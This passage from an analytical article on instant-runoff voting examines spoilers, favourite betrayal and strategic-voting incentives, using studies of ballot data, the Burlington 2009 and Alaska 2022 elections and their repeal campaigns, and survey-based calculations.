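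Graham-Squire and McCune also searched the 182 elections for compromises that would have worked, and found them in seven (3.8 per cent). Three of these are the elections with a spoiler, where the compromise succeeds even if every voter who prefers the new winner to the old one takes part. In the other four, it succeeds only if the number who switch is within certain limits.

One of the four is the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington. With three candidates left, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings about 77,400. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. Of Bunney's supporters, 27,661 ranked Goings second and McCarthy last. If 15,000 of them had ranked Goings first, McCarthy would have come last and Goings would have beaten Bunney.

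The plan works only if between about 14,800 and 26,400 of them switch. If all 27,661 switched, Bunney would drop out and McCarthy would win again. Goings would also be a worse winner for the electorate as a whole, since McCarthy led Goings head-to-head by about 120,000 to 105,000. Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that voters could have worked all this out in advance. Of the seven elections, they think voters might have done so only in Alaska's special election.

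The other three elections needed far fewer voters: about 2,400 in Oakland's 2010 mayoral race, 370 in Ward 3 of Minneapolis in 2017 and 130 in a Berkeley council district in 2016. This is mainly because their electorates were smaller.

In the 2020 race in San Francisco's District 7, Melgar beat Engardio in the final round after Nguyen was eliminated. Engardio could have won through a push-over, in which some of Engardio's supporters ranked Nguyen first so that Melgar was eliminated instead. Graham-Squire and McCune give 800 as a number of supporters that works, but on their figures only numbers from 798 to 802 work. With fewer, Melgar stays ahead of Nguyen, and with more, Nguyen wins or ties the final round.

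A compromise would have been much easier. Of Engardio's supporters, 3,316 ranked Nguyen second and Melgar last. If between 804 and 2,466 of them had ranked Nguyen first, Nguyen would have won. Graham-Squire and McCune do not list this compromise, and they warn that their search program can miss some. Adding it brings the total to at least eight of 182 elections (4.4 per cent) in which some form of favourite betrayal could have helped the voters who used it.

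Durand's tests of coalitional manipulation give a similar figure by a different method. Durand took rankings from 162 political elections, with data from FairVote, and from 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users, then made slightly altered copies of each, for totals of 10,044 and 11,215. A group could have gained by misreporting its preferences in 3.7 per cent of the FairVote copies and 4.1 per cent of the Netflix ones. The FairVote result is less precise than the number of copies suggests, since each election appears 62 times.

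Super Condorcet winners account for nearly all of this resistance. A super Condorcet winner existed in 96.2 per cent of the FairVote copies and 94.1 per cent of the Netflix copies.

Durand's 2026 comparison of voting rules uses the same data. In the Netflix collection, the share of cases in which a group could manipulate IRV stayed below 12 per cent with anywhere from three to eleven candidates. Under IC, the limit is 88 per cent with ten candidates. IRV was the least manipulable of the standard ranked rules, although the two-round system matched it with three candidates. The order of the other rules was much the same in both collections.

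Baldwin's method gives candidates points for their positions on the ballots and eliminates the one with the fewest points in each round. Calia and colleagues found no spoilers under this method in their 444 elections, compared with five under IRV. But Durand found it more open to manipulation through strategic voting than IRV.

Many voters in the FairVote elections ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand filled in the rest of their rankings at random. With four or more candidates, Durand's figures are only an upper limit for favourite betrayal.

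*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) covers 110 more recent contests: 54 of New York City's Democratic primaries from 2021, 52 Alaska elections from 2024, and Portland's four multi-seat council elections from 2024. It uses a different measure, the smallest number of ballots that would have to be added for a losing candidate to win. An algorithm calculated this number, and the rankings the added ballots would need, for each losing candidate within reach of winning. It left the existing ballots unchanged.

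In 95 of the 106 single-winner races, candidates always needed the fewest extra ballots to win when all of those ballots ranked them first. In the other 11, all in New York, at least one candidate could have won with fewer extra ballots if some of them had supported a rival. In District 23, for example, one candidate needed extra ballots equal to 27.0 per cent of the vote, or 20.3 per cent if about a tenth of them went to a rival. Whenever supporting a rival reduced the number of extra ballots needed, that number was still at least 20 per cent of the vote.

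This is reassuring about campaigns that might recruit voters for a rival, but it does not test for favourite betrayal or spoilers. In the 100-voter election with Left, Centre and Right, Centre's smallest winning plan adds ten ballots that rank it first, which raises its first preferences from 26 to 36 and puts Left last. The algorithm would class this as a simple plan. Yet Left is a spoiler in that election, and five of its supporters can gain by ranking another candidate first.

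### How weak a candidate IRV can elect

Critics also worry about who wins when IRV fails. IRV never elects a candidate who loses head-to-head to everyone, because that candidate would lose the final round. It also never elects the candidate with the fewest first preferences. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, measured how often the winner is the weakest of three candidates in some other respect.

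One of their measures is the Borda score, which with three candidates gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Another is the number of voters who rank a candidate last. In their example, six of 19 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, eight B-C-A, four C-A-B and one C-B-A. C is eliminated with five first preferences, and A then beats B by 10 votes to 9. But A has the lowest Borda score, with 16 points against 23 for B and 18 for C, and the most last places, with nine.

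IRV cannot elect the candidate with the most last-place rankings if voters and candidates lie on a line and everyone ranks all three candidates. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so a majority of voters rank one of the outer candidates last. That candidate would lose head-to-head to both rivals, and an IRV winner must beat at least one of them. Even then, IRV can elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

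Only a small fraction of McCune and Wilson's elections had exactly three candidates, so they ran each IRV count until three were left before applying the measures to the ballots. Many ballots then ranked only one of the three. McCune and Wilson assigned second choices to these ballots in the same proportions as those of other voters with the same favourite. For example, if 30 of A's supporters ranked B second and 20 ranked C second, 100 ballots for A alone became 60 with B second and 40 with C second.

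| Elections | Number | Winner had the fewest Borda points | Winner had the most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 401 | 1 (0.2%) | 11 (2.7%) |
| Australia | 325 | 1 (0.3%) | 19 (5.8%) |
| Scotland, one candidate per party | 1,128 | 16 (1.4%) | 38 (3.4%) |
| IAC model | – | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| IC model | – | 2.8% | 7.2% |

Most of the Scottish elections were for several seats, so McCune and Wilson kept only the strongest candidate of each party to make them more like single-winner contests. In real elections, the rates for last places are closer to the models' rates than the spoiler rates are. But a winner having the most last places is weak evidence that the rule chose badly, because a divisive candidate can have a majority of first preferences and still be ranked last by more voters than any other candidate. Any majority rule would elect that candidate.

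McCune and Wilson applied four measures of weakness to the ballots as voters cast them: three versions of the Borda score, which treat unranked candidates differently, and a measure that counts first and second places equally. The winner was the weakest candidate by at least one of these measures in two American and two Australian elections.

One of the two American cases is the cycle in Minneapolis. The other is a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, in which IRV would not have elected the Condorcet winner. Moab is not among the 182 single-winner elections because it was filling more than one seat. One of the two Australian cases, the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, was a centre squeeze. In the other, a 2015 state election in Lismore, the Condorcet winner won but had the lowest score on one version of the Borda count.

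McCune and Wilson found much higher rates in simulations of extremely polarised electorates. In one set of simulations, voters tended to be at one extreme or the other on each of two issues, and about a third ranked only one candidate. IRV elected the candidate who was furthest from the voters on average in 21 per cent of these elections.

### What ballots cannot show

Published ballots are incomplete evidence of what voters want. Across 430 single-seat elections, Calia and colleagues found that 41.8 per cent of voters ranked only one candidate and only 26.4 per cent filled every place on the ballot. In 72 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, voters could not rank every candidate because the ballot allowed too few rankings.

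Graham-Squire and McCune treat all the candidates a voter leaves out as tied for last, so the ballot has no effect on a head-to-head contest between two of them. In the Minneapolis election, 1,572 ballots ranked Arab and neither of the other two finalists, while Gordon led Worlobah by only 73 votes. If the voters in this group who preferred Worlobah outnumbered those who preferred Gordon by more than 73, and nobody else's missing preferences changed anything, Worlobah was the Condorcet winner and the election had no spoiler. An election can also have a spoiler that the ballots don't show, if the missing preferences would have turned the third candidate's narrow head-to-head loss into a win.

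*Simpler Than You Think* filled in the missing preferences on exhausted ballots in several ways and estimated how often the winner would change. In 107 of the 110 elections, a change was very unlikely. One of the three exceptions was New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, where Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes and more than 140,000 ballots were exhausted. If those voters' missing preferences resembled those of other voters with the same first choice, Garcia would probably have won. When the ballots were completed without regard to first choices, Adams almost always stayed ahead. The ballots don't show which assumption is right, and some of these voters may have had no preference between the two candidates.

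Ballots also do not show whether voters ranked the candidates sincerely. If Centre wins the 100-voter election because five Left voters compromise by ranking it first, a researcher who sees only the ballots would record a Condorcet winner, no spoiler and no reason for anyone to betray a favourite. The number of elections in which sincere voting would have produced a spoiler could therefore be higher than the ballots suggest, by an amount that depends on how many voters compromise.

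Ballots also omit candidates who decided not to stand, which affects comparisons between rules in both directions. Calia and colleagues calculated their plurality results by counting the first choices on IRV ballots, so the candidates were those who stood under IRV. They point out that voters might choose differently if they had only one vote. Some candidates would also stay out of a plurality race for fear of splitting the vote, so spoilers may be less common in real plurality elections than the 6.5 per cent calculated from these ballots.

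The British estimates have the opposite problem, because candidates and voters there were responding to plurality voting. The estimates count third-party supporters who voted for one of the two leading candidates, to avoid wasting their vote, as supporters of that candidate. Under IRV, some of them would have ranked the third party first, which would have raised its share and produced more of the close three-way contests in which IRV is most likely to have a spoiler.

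## Two elections with a spoiler: Burlington 2009 and Alaska 2022

Two of the three American IRV elections known to have had a spoiler were centre squeezes: the March 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House. In each, the final-round margin was 3 per cent, and the candidate eliminated just before that round would have beaten either finalist head to head.

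### Burlington, March 2009

Burlington adopted IRV for mayoral elections in 2005 and first used it in 2006, when Bob Kiss of the Vermont Progressive Party won. Kiss stood again in 2009 against the Republican Kurt Wright, the Democrat Andy Montroll and two less prominent candidates.

| Candidate | First preferences | Second round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Wright (Republican) | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
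| Bob Kiss (Progressive) | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Andy Montroll (Democrat) | 2,063 | 2,554 | – |
| Dan Smith (independent) | 1,306 | – | – |
| James Simpson (Green) and write-ins | 71 | – | – |

Smith, Simpson and the write-ins were eliminated together because none of them could still win. Montroll gained more of their ballots than anyone else but was still 427 votes behind Kiss. When Montroll was eliminated, 1,332 of his ballots went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, while 455 ranked neither. Kiss, who had trailed Wright in both earlier rounds, won by 252 votes.

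The city published every ballot, so anyone could count the other head-to-head matchups. *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) reports that Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 588 votes and Wright by 933. Other counts of the same ballots give margins within five votes of these.

Montroll's strength was in second choices. With three candidates left, 2,043 of Kiss's 2,981 ballots put Montroll next, as did 1,510 of Wright's 3,294. Of the 6,517 ballots that ranked at least two of the three, only 865 put Montroll last. The other 87 per cent are consistent with the candidates lying on a line, with Montroll between Kiss and Wright.

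If Wright had withdrawn, Montroll would have met Kiss in the final round and won, so Wright was the spoiler. Unlike in the Minneapolis case, this conclusion does not depend on a few incomplete ballots. Wright was ranked on 1,289 ballots that ranked neither of the other two. For more voters to have preferred Kiss to Montroll than the reverse, at least 939 of those 1,289 voters (73 per cent) would have had to prefer Kiss. Among Wright's supporters who did state a preference, a quarter chose Kiss.

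The 1,510 voters who ranked Wright, Montroll and Kiss in that order got the mayor they liked least. Wright led Montroll by 740 votes in the second round, and every voter who moved from Wright to Montroll would have cut that lead by two. So 371 of them, about a quarter, could have changed the result. Kiss would have had 2,981 votes, Montroll 2,925 and Wright 2,923. Wright would have dropped out, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476. (Some of the 1,510 had ranked Smith or Simpson above Wright, but at least 1,167 had Wright at the top.)

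### Alaska, August 2022

In Alaska, four candidates advance from an open primary to an IRV election. In the special election, one of the four, the independent Al Gross, withdrew. That left a Democrat, Mary Peltola, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, the party's 2008 vice-presidential candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots as follows, leaving out write-ins.

| First choice | Ballots | Begich next | Palin next | Peltola next | Nobody next |
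|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |

After Begich was eliminated, half of his ballots went to Palin and 29 per cent to Peltola, who won by 91,266 to 86,026. Palin would probably still have lost if the 11,290 voters who ranked only Begich had also ranked one of the other two. If their ballots had divided like the other Begich ballots, Palin would have gained about 3,100 votes on Peltola and lost by about 2,200.

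Begich would have beaten both rivals head to head, Peltola by 8,408 votes and Palin by 37,599. The centre squeeze was even clearer than in Burlington, since only 6 per cent of the ballots with at least two rankings put Begich last.

Palin was the spoiler. She led Begich by 5,163 first preferences, and 34,049 of her supporters ranked him second. If 2,582 of those supporters, fewer than 8 per cent, had ranked Begich first, he would have led Palin by 56,392 votes to 56,391 and then beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451.

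These voters could have gained by staying at home. If 5,164 of them had not voted, Palin would have come last and Begich would have won. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of no earlier American IRV election whose ballots showed this "no-show paradox". The Burlington ballots don't quite show it. Removing 741 Wright-Montroll-Kiss ballots eliminates Wright, but Montroll then lacks those votes in the final round and loses to Kiss by 3,476 to 3,323. Critics who reported the paradox there had to assume that some voters who ranked only Wright had an unstated preference.

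### What plurality voting would have done

Here are the head-to-head results for both elections, with the outcome that the same first preferences would have given under plurality.

| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner against IRV winner | Montroll 4,064, Kiss 3,476 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| Condorcet winner against IRV spoiler | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,664 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |
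| IRV winner against IRV spoiler | Kiss 4,313, Wright 4,061 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| Plurality winner | Wright | Peltola |
| Plurality spoilers | Kiss and Montroll | Palin |

In Burlington, plurality would have elected Wright with a third of the vote. Kiss and Montroll would have been spoilers for each other, at least with the race reduced to the three leaders, because either would have beaten Wright head-to-head. IRV improved on that result by electing Kiss, who would have lost only to Montroll. Gierzynski, Hamilton and Smith (2009) published a hostile analysis of the election within weeks but granted that IRV had done better than plurality would have.

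In Alaska, plurality voting would also have elected Peltola, with 40 per cent, and Palin would still have been the spoiler. Burlington's spoiler was the plurality winner and Alaska's was the plurality runner-up, which is the difference between Miller's types 3b and 3a.

Plurality and IRV also put the pressure to compromise on different voters. Under plurality, 367 of Montroll's supporters could have kept Wright out by voting for Kiss. Under IRV, 371 of Wright's supporters could have elected Montroll instead of Kiss by ranking Montroll first. In Burlington, IRV therefore moved the risk of ranking a favourite first from the left of the electorate to the right.

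In Alaska, Palin's supporters had a reason to compromise under both plurality and IRV, but far fewer of them would have had to do so under IRV. To overtake Peltola under plurality, Begich would have needed 21,990 of Palin's votes, more than eight times as many as he needed under IRV.

### The same candidates in November 2022

Alaska voted again for the same House seat twelve weeks later, with the same three main candidates. Peltola led on first preferences, followed by Palin and Begich, and won again. But this time there was no spoiler, because Peltola would also have beaten Begich if Palin had withdrawn.

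Only the head-to-head contest between Begich and Peltola had to change. In August, Begich led by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent among voters who ranked one above the other, so a swing of just over two and a half points was enough to reverse the result. Peltola was the incumbent in November and took about 49 per cent of first preferences, up from 40 in August.

Palin supporters could see from the August ballots that they should have ranked Begich first in that election, but those ballots were a poor guide to November, when ranking him first would have gained them nothing.

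### Can a front-runner be a spoiler?

FairVote quickly rejected the spoiler label for Burlington. Its analyst Terry Bouricius, a former Progressive city councillor, wrote in *More on Warren Smith's and Anthony Gierzynski's flawed analysis* (2009) that a spoiler is normally a candidate with relatively few votes who takes enough of them from a majority to elect somebody the majority opposes. Wright led the first count and narrowly lost the last, and Bouricius had never seen anyone accuse a front-runner of spoiling the chances of the candidate in third place. If Wright counted as a spoiler, he argued, Kiss could too, since Montroll would have won without Kiss in the race.

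The comparison with Kiss fails because the withdrawal test applies only to losers, and Kiss won. Not every loser meets the test, because Kiss would still have won if Smith or Simpson had withdrawn.

The test also does not depend on a candidate's strength, since one with a third of the vote can change a result just as one with 2 per cent can. Bristow-Johnson describes Wright as a serious contender who ran to win and was still a spoiler. Anyone who reserves the word "spoiler" for minor candidates would need another term for Wright's effect on Montroll.

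FairVote's later, narrower definition of a spoiler requires vote-splitting within a majority bloc, and it fits the Alaskan ballots better than its critics allow. Graham-Squire and McCune describe Begich and Palin as splitting the Republican vote, but only 32 per cent of ballots ranked both Republicans above Peltola. Adding the ballots that ranked one Republican and nobody else brings the share to 49.7 per cent, so there was no Republican majority to split. Hutchinson is right that Palin was not a spoiler under that definition.

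Whether or not Palin is called a spoiler, the Alaska election contradicts the promise that people can safely rank their favourite first. The 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second helped to elect Peltola by doing so.

Bouricius's reply about that promise was that Wright's supporters could have betrayed their favourite, but that nobody seems to have done so because the strategy is too hard to work out in advance. This is a fair point about strategy in Burlington. Wright led until the last round and lost it by 252 votes out of 8,374, so a supporter who deserted him in advance would have given up a nearly even chance of winning. But it is an odd defence of the assurance voters were given, because these voters were still at risk even though they couldn't see it.

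In *Response to Faulty Analysis of Burlington IRV Election* (2009), Bouricius had already accepted that Montroll would have beaten either finalist. His argument is about who ought to win, a question of values that the ballots can't settle. Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner can elect a candidate with hardly any first choices, and Bouricius thinks this would reward candidates for offending nobody. He adds that Montroll would also have lost under plurality and in a traditional two-round runoff.

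Bristow-Johnson's remedy keeps the ranked ballot and changes one step of the count. In each round, the two candidates with the fewest votes are compared head-to-head, and the loser is eliminated. A Condorcet winner never loses such a contest, so is never eliminated. In Burlington, Kiss and Montroll would have been the bottom two, and Kiss would have been eliminated. In Alaska, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich.

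### Burlington drops IRV and brings it back

According to *Some Analysis of the 2009 Burlington IRV Election* (Bouricius, 2009), Wright and some supporters initially suggested that the candidate with 33 per cent of first preferences should perhaps have won, a complaint unrelated to spoilers. Wright then softened the complaint and asked for a recount, which he called off partway through.

In December 2009, a group of Republicans and Democrats called One Person, One Vote announced that it had enough signatures to force a referendum. One member said the group had held the signatures back so that the vote would be about IRV and not about Wright or Montroll losing. In March 2010, voters repealed IRV by 3,972 votes to 3,669, or 52 to 48 per cent. Repeal won a majority in only two of the seven wards, both Wright strongholds, but it won those by wide margins.

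During the campaign, critics complained that IRV had eliminated the most popular moderate, Montroll, and elected an extremist. But Kiss had also become unpopular over the finances of Burlington Telecom, the city's telecommunications company, and a local columnist treated the vote as a referendum on the mayor. Kiss and the people who had gathered the signatures disputed this.

The ward results suggest that the repeal passed because of Wright's voters. They may have resented that Wright had led but lost, that they had ended up with Kiss when they could have had Montroll, or both. Only the second grievance is about a spoiler, and the returns don't show how much each one mattered.

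The spoiler effect may have been why voters repealed IRV, but the rule the city went back to would have produced the same winner in 2009. Under that rule, the top two candidates meet in a runoff if nobody passes 40 per cent. On the 2009 ballots, Montroll would again have come third and Kiss would have beaten Wright in the runoff. Gierzynski and colleagues complained that the referendum had offered no better alternative. A year later, voters rejected a proposal to raise the threshold to 50 per cent, by 58 to 42. Critics of the proposal saw it as Kiss's attempt to bring IRV back by another route.

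Burlington's council voted 6 to 5 in 2020 to reinstate IRV. Mayor Miro Weinberger vetoed the measure but accepted a version limited to council elections, which voters approved in March 2021 by 64 to 36 per cent. In 2023 voters extended IRV to the mayor's office, and the city first used the wider rules in March 2024.

Opponents of IRV outside Burlington cite the 2009 race as proof that the system is doomed to fail and be repealed. Sightline (2017), a research group that favours IRV, rejects that reading. When the former governor Howard Dean campaigned for the return of IRV, he assured people that they could "still get your second-choice vote". Bristow-Johnson replied that 1,510 of Wright's voters had not got theirs in 2009.

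### Alaska votes on repeal twice

Palin, the spoiler in Alaska, was also among the first to complain. After the August election she called the system "crazy", "convoluted" and "confusing", and Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, called it a scam to rig elections. Begich had a better case against the system, because a majority preferred him to the winner.

The first repeal attempt, in 2024, failed by 743 votes, with 160,973 against repeal and 160,230 in favour after a recount. The second, Ballot Measure 2 in November 2026, lost by 54 to 46 per cent. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), published by FairVote, reports that this was the widest margin in Alaska's three votes on the system, including its adoption in 2020.

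The spoiler and the squeeze of August 2022 seem to have had little influence on the 2026 campaign. Percival reports that critics called the system confusing and objected that it let little-known candidates advance and encouraged stronger ones to withdraw after the primary. Defenders stressed that voters could support a less prominent candidate and still choose between the finalists. The measure would also have ended the open primary and repealed rules on disclosing political donations, so voters were not judging IRV alone.

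Party explains more of the vote. Republicans were the main backers of repeal, according to *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (Stone, 2026). *Ranked-choice repeal trails, with less crossover voting than in 2024* (Alaska News, 2026) found that, when the count was still incomplete, only about one in eight voters who ranked the Republican senator Dan Sullivan first had voted to keep the system.

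The squeeze may still have mattered indirectly, since it made Republicans lose a House seat that one of their candidates would have won in a two-way race. But Begich has since won that seat under the same rules, and he held it in 2026 by 51.35 to 48.65 per cent.

The word "spoiler" did come up in 2026, over the Senate race, in which Senator Sullivan shared the ballot with a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan. The New York Times reported that operatives aligned with Peltola, now running for the Senate, had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola and the teacher denied the allegations, and state and federal authorities opened criminal investigations, according to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026).

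Whatever the investigators find, there was no spoiler under the withdrawal test. Peltola won 50.14 per cent of first preferences, so she would have beaten the senator even if every ballot for the other candidates had gone to him. Huang's figures suggest that few of those ballots would have. When FairVote continued the count until two candidates remained, 34 per cent of the teacher's ballots went to Peltola and 23 per cent to the senator.

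## Whether a single voter should betray a favourite: calculations from surveys

Wright's and Palin's supporters could work out their best ballots only after election offices had published the votes. Before an election, voters have only polls and guesses, and any one ballot almost never changes the result. To choose between two ballots, a voter has to compare how often each would change the winner, for better or worse.

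Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki made this comparison for about 220,000 survey respondents in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Politics*. They found that, on average, voters have much less to gain from voting strategically under IRV than under plurality. They summarise the article in a JOP Blog post, *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*.

### When a single ballot matters

One ballot changes the winner only if the other ballots leave two candidates tied, or within a vote of each other, at a point where their order decides the election. Theorists call this a pivotal event. Under plurality, the tie must be for first place. Under IRV, it can be in the final round or for last place in an earlier round, where the ballot decides who is eliminated.

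Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, calls a ballot directly pivotal if ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, and indirectly pivotal if ranking one candidate makes another one win. The second kind can be perverse. In an invented Alaskan election, 240,000 other voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye, Begich, Palin, Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich, Bye, Palin, Peltola |
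| 60,000 | Palin, Peltola, Begich, Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola, Bye, Begich, Palin |

Bye loses every tie-break and Palin wins every one. Bye therefore drops out first, Begich and Palin tie on 60,000 votes, Begich drops out, and Palin wins another tie against Peltola. If one more voter ranks Bye, Begich and Palin in that order and leaves Peltola off, Begich drops out first instead of Bye. Bye then has 60,001 votes to Palin's 60,000, so Palin drops out, and all of Palin's ballots go to Peltola, who wins. The extra voter gets their last choice by voting, but would have got their third choice by staying at home.

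Baltz derives a formula for the probability that a ballot is pivotal with any number of candidates. In simple simulations, this probability was similar under IRV and plurality, and Baltz suggests that the two systems may therefore offer similar strategic opportunities. The simulations alone don't show this, because they compare voting with not voting, and a sincere ballot can be pivotal as easily as an insincere one. Measuring the temptation to betray a favourite requires comparing two possible ballots from the same voter.

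### Left first or Centre first?

Take a voter who ranks Left, Centre and Right in that order, and suppose that the other ballots leave Left and Centre tied for last place. Right is then sure to reach the final round. If the voter ranks Left first, Centre drops out and Left faces Right. If the voter ranks Centre first, Centre faces Right instead. There are four possibilities:

- Only Centre would beat Right. Betrayal elects Centre instead of Right.
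- Only Left would beat Right. Betrayal elects Right instead of Left.
- Both would beat Right. Betrayal elects Centre instead of Left.
- Neither would beat Right. Right wins either way.

Let u(Left), u(Centre) and u(Right) be how much the voter values each result. The expected gain from putting Centre first is then

P(only Centre would beat Right) × [u(Centre) − u(Right)]
− P(only Left would beat Right) × [u(Left) − u(Right)]
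− P(both would beat Right) × [u(Left) − u(Centre)].

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.25, which leaves 0.40 for the case where Right wins regardless, and let u(Left) = 1 and u(Right) = 0. A voter who values Centre at 0.6 gains 0.30 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.03 by betraying Left. For a voter with the same ranking and beliefs who values Centre at 0.4, the result is 0.12 − 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.08, so this voter should stay with Left.

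The formula is simpler than it looks. With Left worth 1 and Right worth 0, it reduces to

P(Centre would beat Right) × u(Centre) − P(Left would beat Right).

In the example, the expected gain from betrayal is 0.55 × u(Centre) − 0.30, which is positive when u(Centre) is above about 0.55. In this tie, betrayal never raises the voter's expected utility if Left is at least as likely as Centre to beat Right, and always raises it if Left has no chance against Right and Centre has some. Eggers and Nowacki use that extreme case to explain the problem on the JOP Blog.

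In Burlington, Wright lost to Kiss by only 3 points. If Wright's supporters had given him an even chance against Kiss and given Montroll a 90 per cent chance, ranking Montroll first in this tie for last place would have made sense only for those who valued Montroll above 0.56 on a scale from 0 for Kiss to 1 for Wright. But the calculation needs the chances that would hold if the tie occurred. If Wright had tied for last place, he would have been doing worse than expected and would probably have had less than an even chance in the final round.

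The probability of the tie multiplies the whole expression, so it affects the size of the gain but not its sign, unless other kinds of tie favour the opposite choice.

### The other ties

Four other kinds of tie can occur in a three-candidate count. The table shows how each one affects the same voter, who prefers Left, then Centre, then Right, and is thinking of ranking Centre first.

| Tie among the other ballots | What putting Centre first does | Which way it pushes |
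|---|---|---|
| Left and Right for last place | can let Right into the final round against Centre, in place of Left | against betrayal |
| Centre and Right for last place | puts Centre into the final round against Left, in place of Right | for betrayal if Right would beat Left; against if Left would beat Right but lose to Centre |
| Left and Centre in the final round | elects Centre instead of Left | against betrayal |
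| Right and either of the others in the final round | nothing, since both ballots rank Right last | neither way |

A tie between Left and Right for last place never favours betrayal, because the final round is between the voter's first and second choices if Left survives, whereas the voter's last choice could win if Right survives.

The second row includes the push-over strategy. A voter who expects Left to beat Right but lose to Centre would do best to rank Right first, so that Centre is eliminated.

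To decide properly, a voter has to estimate how likely each tie is, multiply that by how much the outcome matters to them, and add up the results. Few voters would do this, but a computer can do it for any electorate.

### One electorate worked through

Eggers's software package *pivotprobs* calculates the probability of each of these ties. Its documentation includes an example IRV election with 15,000 voters, in which two candidates, here called Right and Centre, are each expected to win 35 per cent of first preferences and the third, Left, 30 per cent. Centre is the expected Condorcet winner and would beat Right by 55 to 45 and Left by 65 to 35.

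Nobody knows the exact shares in advance, so the package represents beliefs about them with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of assigning probabilities to sets of shares that add up to 100 per cent. One number sets how precise these beliefs are. In the example it is 85, so a forecast of 35 per cent for a candidate is typically wrong by about five percentage points.

For a voter who ranks Left, Centre, Right, moving Centre to the top raises Centre's probability of winning by 30 in 100,000 and lowers Right's by 24 and Left's by 6. The move therefore helps the voter if Centre is worth more than about 0.20 to them, where Left is worth 1 and Right 0. Most of the benefit comes from cases where Left and Centre tie for last place and Centre would go on to beat Right but Left would not.

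The same calculation for every kind of voter, assuming that everyone else votes sincerely, gives the following results.

| True ranking | Expected share of voters | Best insincere first choice | Pays if the second choice is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, Centre, Right | 20% | Centre | 0.20 |
| Left, Right, Centre | 10% | none | – |
| Centre, Left, Right | 15% | none | – |
| Centre, Right, Left | 20% | none | – |
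| Right, Centre, Left | 30% | Centre | 0.81 |
| Right, Left, Centre | 5% | Left | 0.58 |

If the values that voters put on their second choices were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 24 per cent of this electorate could expect to gain from an insincere ballot under IRV. Under plurality, with the same first preferences and uncertainty, only Left supporters who valued their second choice above about 0.69 could expect to gain, and they make up roughly 9 per cent of the electorate. The average gain, counting everyone who cannot gain as zero, would be three to four times as large under IRV as under plurality.

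So in some electorates, IRV gives voters more reason to vote strategically than plurality does. In this one, Left is strong enough that its supporters would give up a real chance of winning if they deserted it under plurality. Under IRV, Left's strength mainly raises the risk that Centre is eliminated.

### What 160 surveys show

Such close three-way races are not typical, and Eggers and Nowacki studied voters' real preferences from 160 election surveys. For each respondent, they calculated the expected value of a sincere ballot and of the best possible ballot, under plurality and under IRV. The difference between the two ballots' values is what that voter could expect to gain from strategy. They average this gain across voters and surveys to measure how susceptible a voting system is to strategy.

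Eggers and Nowacki repeated the calculation while varying how accurately voters can foresee the result and how many of the other voters are strategic. Earlier research had mostly assumed that everyone else votes sincerely. Eggers and Nowacki also believe their measure is the first of its kind to allow for voters' uncertainty.

If voters have fairly precise beliefs about the likely result and few of them vote strategically, the average gain from strategic voting is about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The ratio rises when voters' beliefs are less precise and more of them vote strategically.

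When beliefs are precise and everyone else votes sincerely, the share of voters who could gain from an insincere ballot is higher on average under IRV than under plurality, and in some electorates it is much higher. The average gain across all voters is still only a fifth as large under IRV, so voters who can gain under IRV typically gain less than a fifth as much as those who can gain under plurality.

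This pattern makes sense if most electorates have two leading candidates and a weaker third. Under plurality, the third candidate's supporters can help break the most likely tie, between the two leaders, only by deserting their favourite. Under IRV, their ballots transfer to one of the leaders anyway, so deserting their favourite can help only in rarer ties.

Opportunities to gain from betrayal under IRV tend to disappear when voters' beliefs become less precise. A likely reason, based on the formula for a tie between Left and Centre, is that voters who know little about the final round must give the two similar chances against Right. Betrayal then helps only those who like Centre nearly as much as Left. Under plurality, voters need to know only that their favourite is a distant third, which even a rough poll can show.

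Eggers and Nowacki's main analysis keeps preferences fixed when the voting system changes. Their main conclusions held when they let the system affect voters' preferences or the number of parties. Their figures describe only voters' incentives, and experiments on actual voters address whether people act on them.

### What happens when other voters are strategic too

Strategic voting by other people has opposite effects under the two systems. Suppose that, in the electorate with 15,000 voters, half of those who prefer Left, then Centre, then Right have decided to put Centre first, and that everyone knows it. The expected first preferences become 45 per cent for Centre, 35 for Right and 20 for Left.

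Under IRV, a tie between Left and Centre for last place is now about 60 times less likely. Centre is nearly safe from elimination, so the remaining Left supporters would gain almost nothing by ranking Centre first, and they can rank Left first.

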